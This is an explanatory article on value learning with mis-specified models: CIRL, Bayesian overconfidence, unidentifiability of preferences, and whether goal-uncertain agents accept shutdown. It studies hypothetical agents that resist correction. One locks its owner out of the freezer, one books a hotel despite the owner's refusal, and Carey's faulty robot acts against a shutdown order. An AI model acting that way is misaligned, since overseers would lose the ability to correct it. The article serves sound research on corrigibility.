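# Value learning with a wrong model: what worst-case, ensemble and conservative methods can and cannot protect

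## What is value learning, and how can its model be wrong?

Value learning is an approach to building artificial agents that infer their goal from people instead of having it written down for them. The agent starts out uncertain about the goal and learns about it from what people do, what they choose, or which of two results they say they prefer. This approach responds to an old difficulty with written goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. The best plan under that rule is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. Most people can see that this is wrong, but few could write a rule that excludes every such plan, so it seems sensible to have the machine infer the rule from behaviour.

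To infer values, a learner has to assume a model of what people might want and a model of how their wants lead to actions. If either model is wrong, the agent can confidently pursue a goal that nobody has. Researchers call an error in either model mis-specification.

### The parts of a value learner

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers meaning better. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does next, given what it has seen so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

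Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two gaps in that idea. A robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning should not conclude that it wants coffee for itself. And a person who knows the robot is watching may do better to explain and demonstrate than to make the coffee efficiently. Their remedy is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that it depends on. In their toy case, the two make office supplies, and *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Since the human does not act again, the robot's best choice depends on its average estimate of θ. It should make all paperclips if that average is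 above 5/9, all staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

They also proved that the players lose nothing if the robot's actions depend only on the current state of the world and its belief about θ. This makes the games easier to solve. It also means that everything the person has done affects such a robot's behaviour only through that belief, so nothing else can compensate if the belief is wrong. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning methods for a repeated version of these games. The methods approach a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint reward, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

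The belief comes from Bayes' rule. Before any evidence, the agent gives each candidate θ a probability, the prior. It also needs a human model, which states how likely a person with reward parameter θ is to make each choice. After observing choices c₁ to cₙ, the agent holds the posterior:

P(θ | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(c₁ | θ) × … × P(cₙ | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. For the human model, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a common form, the Boltzmann-rational human:

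P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ))

Here R(c; θ) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably people choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best one. The model assumes that people often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make ones that lose a lot, and it cannot represent systematic mistakes.

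Today's language models learn from people by a simplified version of the same scheme. In the classic recipe, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model (a network that gives any text a score) to those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual fitting formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. The reward model therefore contains a model of the human, which treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared scale. This method is now one training stage among several, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on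 tasks with checkable answers. Where no automatic check exists, comparisons and rubrics (written scoring criteria) are the dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, though it describes the aim of this later training as behaviour that fits a written constitution. A typical reward model outputs one score and keeps no probabilities over rival reward functions. Ensembles of reward models are an attempt to recover some of that uncertainty.

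### Four kinds of error

The true reward function may be missing from the agent's hypotheses. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines designers who get one sign wrong. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, but the agent's formula gives 2 + 52θ. The alternative is worth 1. If θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the person, while the agent values it at 54. The agent is uncertain only about θ, and learning θ does not help because the faulty formula ranks the action above the alternative for either value.

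Some philosophers would say that the true reward is always missing from the list of candidates. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. If so, no function that assigns a single number to each outcome can represent human values completely, and no list of such functions can include a correct one. This conclusion depends on Berlin's thesis, which many philosophers dispute. Carey reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds, arguing that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so designers will use shortcuts that leave things out.

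A wrong prior is often the mildest of these errors. If the agent initially gives the truth one chance in a million, a series of informative choices can bring the odds to even, provided they are together a million times likelier under the truth than under its rivals. A wrong prior does damage when the agent has to act before that evidence arrives, or when the truth's prior probability is exactly zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the effect is the same as leaving the hypothesis out of the model.

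An agent with a wrong model of humans misreads evidence it has observed correctly. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper notices only one of two packs of peanuts, the expensive one with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, simulated a subtler case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that may matter a lot to her, and she puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes she plans rationally, apart from random noise, assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it takes. When she does finish, the model treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second model, which allows for people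 who overweight the present, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

The agent can also merge actions that differ in value. Carey describes a person who always chooses a good action *a⁺* over a bad one *a⁻*. The agent's software records both as the same action, *a*, but whenever the agent performs *a*, it actually does *a⁻*. Before trusting the agent, the designers might test how well it predicts the person's choices. It would score perfectly, because it predicts *a* and observes *a*. It would then do *a⁻* indefinitely. No amount of data in that format can recover the distinction, because it is lost before inference starts.

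### Growing confident in the least bad hypothesis

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realizability, which Demski and Garrabrant define in *Embedded Agency* (2019) as the prior giving at least some probability to the process that generates the observations. When this assumption fails, an agent usually becomes more sure of itself, and a small example shows why.

A person prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla but habitually reaches for vanilla, taking it 14 times out of 20 and chocolate the other 6. A robot that fetches desserts starts with even odds on two hypotheses, "prefers chocolate" and "prefers vanilla". It doesn't account for habits and assumes that people take the flavour they prefer 99% of the time and the other flavour 1% of the time. (The agents in Carey's examples similarly assume that the human picks the best action more than 99% of the time.) Each vanilla choice is 99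 times more likely if the person prefers vanilla, so it multiplies the odds of a vanilla preference by 99, and each chocolate choice divides them by 99. The 6 chocolate choices cancel 6 of the vanilla choices, and the remaining 8 leave the robot with odds of 99⁸, about 10¹⁶ to 1, that the person prefers vanilla.

The robot's arithmetic is correct. Its list included the true taste, with a starting probability of one half, but not the combination of taste and habit that produced the choices. Realizability requires that combination to be on the list.

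The data did give reason to doubt the assumed 1% error rate. If vanilla lovers slip 1% of the time, six slips in twenty visits should occur in about one in 30 million such records. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. "Prefers chocolate" would require fourteen slips, which is far less likely, so the robot favours "prefers vanilla" by a huge margin. With an assumed error rate of 30%, the odds would have been only about 880 to 1, but the robot would still have been wrong about the flavour.

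The general result uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data the world really produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier the data are under the true process than under a given hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that when the truth lies outside the prior, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out mild conditions for a finite list of hypotheses: the divergences are finite, one hypothesis has the smallest, and every hypothesis has some prior probability. If the person keeps taking vanilla 70% of the time, the divergence per choice is about 0.78 for "prefers vanilla" and 2.62 for "prefers chocolate". Both hypotheses describe the person poorly, but more choices in the same proportion make the posterior more certain of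 "prefers vanilla", because the difference of 1.84 adds up with every choice. After forty visits, the odds in its favor are near 10³² to 1.

The robot can become almost certain of one hypothesis even when two are tied for least wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) works through such a case. Suppose the person at the freezer chooses a flavour by flipping a fair coin. Over a hundred visits, one flavour could easily lead by ten through luck, and that lead gives the robot odds of 99¹⁰, about 10²⁰ to 1, in favour of whichever flavour is ahead. Later flips may reverse those odds.

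Demski and Garrabrant point out that even without realizability, a Bayesian's total logarithmic prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most log(1/π), where π is that hypothesis's prior probability. For the dessert robot the excess is at most log 2, however long it watches. This guarantee covers only prediction. The posterior may still swing back and forth forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables may be bad. Steinhardt and Evans are surely right that nobody observes a reward function directly, so it is a hidden variable. The robot can therefore correctly predict vanilla at the next visit and still bring the wrong dessert.

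According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the effect of a false model on the quantities of interest can range "from non-existent to profound". The paper recommends testing the model against the data using methods outside Bayes' rule. Calculating the one-in-30-million figure is such a test, and a robot that ran it could have called for help. The same test would detect no problem in Carey's example of merged actions, because the model's predictions there are perfect.

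### Performance and correction

Designers who cannot rule out such errors will want to be able to step in. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. In their informal account, such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. They expect agents to resist correction by default, because an agent that maximises some utility function (called a reward function here) will usually expect a lower score if people switch it off or rewrite its goal.

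For formal work they narrowed this to a shutdown button and asked for a utility function that meets at least five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives no incentive for the agent to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. It gives an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
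5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. If the agent values shutdown too little, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it values shutdown too much, it gains by alarming them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that satisfied the whole list.

Soares and colleagues also did not think that uncertainty about the goal would be enough. They described an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left to find out what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they would expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The agent is uncertain about which drug to use, but not about the instruction, which is where the mistake lies. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan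 and colleagues, 2016) later showed that an agent unsure of its goal has a reason to let a rational human switch it off, but the proof assumes that the agent's beliefs are sound.

The fifth desideratum concerns performance, or how well the agent does its job, and the other four concern correction. A wrong model threatens both, and either can fail without the other. A robot that brings vanilla every evening to an owner who prefers chocolate, but stops when told, performs badly and accepts correction. If it instead happens to choose chocolate and then locks the freezer against its owner, it performs well until the owner's doctor forbids sugar, and then the owner cannot correct it. Performance can be measured by how much true reward is lost compared with the best available choice. Judging correction requires looking at what the agent does when someone tries to press the button, and at what it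 did beforehand to make that attempt more or less likely.

The two become linked when an agent has no separate mechanism for obeying and treats an objection as one more observation. Suppose the owner of the dessert robot says, after those twenty visits, "I prefer chocolate", and the robot assumes the usual 1% chance of a slip. The odds for vanilla drop from 99⁸ to 99⁷. The robot would need eight such statements to return to even odds, or eighty after two hundred visits with the same habit.

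## How far can a wrong model of the human distort the values that are learned?

The dessert robot fetched vanilla for a chocolate lover because its model of people did not account for habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both the right human model and the person's tastes, however much of it the robot sees. Having the robot learn the model from the same behaviour as the tastes would therefore not be enough to fix the error.

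### Behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R). Even perfect data on that policy cannot rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Caution helps little, because whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss that any policy could incur.

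This result holds even when the learner prefers simple explanations, which is usually enough to rule such results out. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. In the Boltzmann formula, for instance, flipping the sign of β and of every reward leaves their product unchanged. An owner who chooses vanilla on 70% of visits might therefore like vanilla and usually take the flavour they prefer, or like chocolate and usually take the flavour they like less.

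Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In any programming language that can express a double negation briefly, adding two minus signs to an explanation changes this length by at most a small constant, *c* bits. If the prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, neither explanation starts out more than 2ᶜ times as probable as the other. Both predict the data equally well, so no further observation changes the ratio of their probabilities.

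Some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are also among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy, or that the person is perfectly rational and values each action because it is the one they take. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account would be longer, since it would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this only as a conjecture, but the problem of the negated pair does not depend on it. Even if the true account were the shortest, its negation would be almost as short.

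Preferences are still knowable. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, and that a learner needs some of these too. Labels are one way to supply them. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of behaviour paired with the known reward behind each. They proved that, with enough data, the method approaches the best possible inference if behaviour follows the same distribution in training and in use. However, somebody must already know the reward for the training tasks, and value learning exists because people often cannot write the reward down.

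### Which human models tolerate which errors

Most methods assume a model of how a person's reward produces their behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far a real person may depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. The person's true reward is R\*, and a rule g turns it into behaviour. The learner assumes a different rule, f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate ask whether R_h has the same best policies as R\* and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

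They examined three common human models. In the optimality model, people always take the best action. The Boltzmann-rational model uses the formula from the previous section, with each action's long-run value in place of its immediate reward. In the maximum causal entropy model, people maximise reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping their choices random.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
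|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action is always the likeliest and every action has some chance | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the same verdict on maximum causal entropy.

The Boltzmann row explains what went wrong at the freezer. An owner who prefers chocolate and takes it on only 51% of visits would eventually teach the robot the right favourite, even though the robot expects mistakes on 1% of visits. The actual owner's habit makes the worse option the likelier one, and no value of β can correct for that. (A negative β could, but then the robot would need to know in advance that its owner usually chooses badly.)

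### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

A human model also contains a discount rate, γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the dynamics, the probabilities of what follows each action. The 2022 paper showed that any error in either can give the learned reward different best policies from the true one. Skalse and Abate thought at the time that a slight error would still leave the policies similar.

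Skalse and Abate tested that supposition in a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and found it false. They measure the distance between two reward functions by removing the parts that do not affect the ranking of policies, scaling what remains to length one, and halving the distance between the results. Rewards that rank policies identically are at distance 0, and opposite rewards are at distance 1. They proved that, for any two different discount rates, however close, the model guarantees no error bound below 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees between the two scaled rewards. The same holds for any two different dynamics.

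A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can do this. Suppose the robot assumes that the person's discount factor is γ = 0.99. Give each situation s a potential Φ(s), and add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole course of action, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, which no action can change. The robot's model therefore predicts the same behaviour with or without the additions, so the robot cannot learn from behaviour which version of the reward is right. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the additions no longer cancel, and each move into s′ adds a net 0.01 × Φ(s′). A potential of 1,000 at one situation then becomes a bonus of 10 on every visit, which may outweigh everything the person cares about.

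A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms, with a reward of 1,000 for entering the left room and −1,000 for the right. If the robot thinks the chances are equal, it calculates an average reward of zero, and its model predicts the same behaviour as if both rewards were zero. If the true chance of the left room is 51%, the average reward is actually 20.

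Skalse and Abate also proved more generally that, in any human model where small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward into nearly its opposite. The resulting harm can be small, however. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 values chocolate at 0.01 more than vanilla. They choose chocolate 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference would choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the recorded frequencies therefore reverses the inferred taste. The distance measure treats this as a total failure because it ignores scale, but the person loses almost nothing by getting the wrong dessert. The results on discount rates and dynamics are more serious, because the leftover bonus can be as large as the potential allows.

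A designer could rule out huge potentials by allowing only certain kinds of reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that this may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the person's true reward is one of the allowed kinds.

### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too start with a worst case. Their learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under its human model. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

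In a simplified version of Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when that number equals θ. The robot sees the person choose 0.9 once and infers that θ is high. The person's θ is actually close to zero, but people with such a θ are a billion times more drawn to numbers in a window around 0.9, which is so narrow that their overall behaviour looks almost normal. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to be exactly where the data happen to fall.

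Their positive result rules out such spikes. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choices and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. Then:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c, a different constant from the one above, is the least amount by which the log-probability of an action curves as θ changes. Hong and colleagues assume that c is greater than zero for both the true and the assumed behaviour, a condition they call strong log-concavity. Informally, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise must not make it attractive again. They also assume that the data determine a single value of θ. Many natural biases seem to satisfy strong log-concavity, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that does not.

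For a maximum-entropy model, they bound D when the assumed discount rate γ₁ differs from the true rate γ₂:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

An error in the dynamics gives a similar bound, also proportional to the size of the error. But a proportional bound can still be large. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound on D is 500, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee.

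The experimental results were better than that figure suggests. In small grid mazes, simulated people discounted the future too steeply or underestimated a 30% chance of slipping off course, and modest errors in the model of these people led to modest errors in the learned reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's location became more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players.

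Both sets of theorems are correct. They don't conflict because Hong and colleagues assume there is none of the ambiguity that produces the results on discount rates and dynamics. Adding a potential changes the reward without changing the predicted behaviour, so the log-probability does not curve in that direction, c is zero and the bound no longer applies. This ambiguity could not arise in their experiments because each had a single unknown number, such as the value of a goal or the position of the pad. The two groups also measure error differently. A tiny reward and its negative have nearly the same parameters but rank all policies in opposite orders, so a learner can satisfy Hong and colleagues' bound and still fail by Skalse and Abate's measure.

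*Human irrationality* (2021) found that even a rough model of human bias can be worth having, based on tests with randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Assuming Boltzmann rationality for a person with some other bias made inference much worse. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often far better, and even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

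### Learning from imperfect teachers

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly relaxes the assumption of a near-optimal person and puts another assumption in its place.

One approach removes the ambiguity by watching the person in different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner chooses the dynamics under which an expert gives each demonstration. After n rounds, the worst shortfall across the available dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n. If the expert is slightly mistaken, or the learner assumes the wrong temperature (the equivalent of β), the guarantee gains an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. More demonstrations from the same expert do not remove this error. New environments also do not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's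 problem, because a negated planner with a negated reward matches the person's behaviour in all of them.

Several suboptimal demonstrators can sometimes replace an optimal one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Under any reward the learner keeps, the truly optimal policy then falls short of the best policy for that reward by at most d + ε. Here ε is the average limit for some mixture of the demonstrators, and d is the distance between that mixture and the truly optimal policy, measured by the share of time each spends on each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. A second bound requires only that the demonstrators be varied enough to rule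 out each badly wrong reward, even if no mixture of them is near-optimal.

Kim and colleagues also constructed cases where their own bound is arbitrarily small, while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error. All of this depends on demonstrators declaring accurate limits on how far they fall short. If a demonstrator declares a limit of 0.05 but falls short by 0.2, the learner may discard the true reward.

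People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person whose total loss from poor choices over T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. When there is only one situation, an observer who always copies the person's last action loses at most 1 + f(T), so the best action is easy to learn. The rest of the reward function is harder to learn, because for any method of inference, there is some such person for whom the error in the estimated rewards keeps growing in proportion to T. For example, someone who quickly settles on thrillers never reveals whether they would choose a comedy over a western. If the person instead converges to Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β, they still occasionally choose the other options, and the observer can recover the rewards from how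 often each action occurs.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to test whether the evidence is sufficient for a given task. They consider every reward function consistent with the evidence, which they call the feasible reward set, and calculate the smallest worst-case loss that any decision could guarantee. They call this loss the uninformativeness of the evidence. Suppose a robot infers only that its owner likes vanilla at least as much as chocolate, with each rated from 0 to 1. For choosing a dessert, the uninformativeness is zero, because vanilla is never the worse choice. For estimating how much more the owner likes vanilla, it is 0.5, because the difference could be anything from 0 to 1 and the safest guess, the midpoint, could be off by 0.5. But the calculation requires the true reward to be in the set. If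 the robot mistook a habit for a preference and the owner actually prefers chocolate by a full point, choosing vanilla loses that point even though the calculated uninformativeness was zero.

### Small errors in the reward, large losses in the result

An almost correct reward function can lead to a terrible outcome. People often choose something because of what it leads to, and a learner can mistake such a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse a world with three states. An agent in the common state gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, where it can stay or move on to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

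If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value, which counts what a state leads to. The intermediate state, one step from the goal, then appears to be worth almost 2 per step, and the full cycle only about 1. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing in any fixed share of long-run value, however small, has the same effect once M is large enough and ε small enough.

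Standard preference learning can itself mistake long-run value for reward. The usual formula assumes that people compare two clips by the reward each one contains. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people also consider where each clip is heading, and they compare single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals long-run value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value. Their theorems on bad outcomes cover only the three-state world, but they expect similar trouble wherever valuable goals are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

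In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how many states a learned value function can misjudge before a powerful optimiser might ruin the outcome. They assume a finite number N of world states, each valued from 0 to 1, and training that limits the share of states on which the agent disagrees with people. If people consider no state perfect, training can permit a catastrophic value function whenever that limit is at least 1/N, or one state. In their railway example, two switches give four settings. The agent agrees with people about three but gives the fourth, a collision, a value of 1. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and misjudging one is still enough for a catastrophe.

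If people consider k states perfect (and use at least three different values overall), the threshold rises to (k + 1)/N. In a continuous version of the model, catastrophic value functions can pass no matter how strict the limit is. These theorems prove only that such functions exist, without showing that training is likely to produce one, and they assume an optimiser of unlimited power. They still show why a low average error is weak evidence about what happens when an agent searches for the highest score.

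Inference can tolerate a wrong estimate of how noisy people's choices are, and habits that still leave the best option as the most frequent choice. It can also tolerate moderate errors about people's foresight or beliefs if only a few numbers are unknown and each visibly affects behaviour. It fails when a habit makes people usually choose the worse option, or when the discount rate is slightly wrong and almost any reward function is allowed. Treating means as ends can be ruinous even to a small degree. A designer cannot tell from the observed choices which of these cases applies, because a wrong model can fit those choices perfectly.

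## Does an agent that is unsure of its goal still accept shutdown when its model is wrong?

An agent that has learned the wrong values does less harm if people can still switch it off. Assistance games seem to provide for this without any special mechanism, since a robot that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to defer when they object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this as the off-switch game and proved that such a robot never gains by disabling its switch if the person is rational. But the strength of this reason depends on the robot's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and a wrong model can distort that estimate too.

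### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0).

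If the robot does not wait, it can do no better than max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Its gain from deferring is therefore:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm, even if it considers one of these very unlikely.

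The gain from deferring can be tiny, though. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the robot puts the chance of harm at 31%, and deferring gains about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it puts the chance at about 3 in 10 million, and deferring gains about 10⁻⁸. Almost any downside to asking, such as a second's delay, would then make the robot act without asking.

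The dessert robot from the earlier sections is in this position. After twenty visits to the freezer, it gives odds of about 10¹⁶ to 1 that its owner prefers vanilla. If the right dessert is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, the robot calculates that asking before serving vanilla would gain about 10⁻¹⁶. The owner actually prefers chocolate and would refuse the vanilla, so asking would gain 1 every evening.

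### When the person may answer wrongly

A robot that knows people make mistakes has a reason not to ask them before acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. Giving the child an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

Much smaller error rates can have the same effect. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she instead gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε, which falls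 below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

The same calculation works for other beliefs. If the robot would otherwise act, it prefers asking as long as ε is below the gain from a rational answer divided by the average absolute value of U.

| Robot's belief about U | Gain if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot still asks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
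| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.2 | about 10⁻⁸ | about 1 in 100 million |

Real people probably err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the Boltzmann model, in which the person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 1, the robot with a standard deviation of 2 still expects to gain about 0.21 by asking, but the one with a standard deviation of 0.2 expects to lose about 0.26, because it thinks the person would wrongly refuse a good action about a quarter of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Its model implies that the robot prefers asking to acting exactly when the harm it expects correct refusals to prevent is greater than the benefit it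 expects to lose through mistaken ones.

Neth points out that a robot can value information and still not defer. Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time. If she refuses the hotel, Rob calculates a 16% chance that she wants it. Since she would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, Rob's best choice is still to book it. Rob is willing to hear her answer but would ignore it.

This is sensible from Rob's point of view, and it may even be good for Alice if Rob's prior is reasonable. Neth worries about a strange prior. Assistance games appealed to people partly because nobody knows how to write down the correct reward function, and a robot that always deferred would make that ignorance less dangerous. Once the robot allows for human error, whether it defers depends on its prior over reward functions, and Neth suggests that getting this prior right is presumably just as hard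 as writing down the correct reward function.

Designers might try to avoid this problem by making the robot believe that people never err. Neth doubts that this would work, because a robot needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many of its tasks. A robot that believed this would also treat every careless approval as proof that the plan was good. Designers could instead make the robot much less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy reading of what the person wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose between.

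### A shutdown order that carries no information

Carey showed that a single programming error can remove the incentive. In the sign-error example from the first section, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, a faulty robot values it at 2 + 52θ, and a safe alternative is worth 1. Carey supposes that the robot has the faulty formula in 10% of cases, while θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the action is worth −50 to the person. The person orders the safe alternative, but the robot takes the action anyway, because its formula gives the action a value above 1 whether θ is 0 or 1. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

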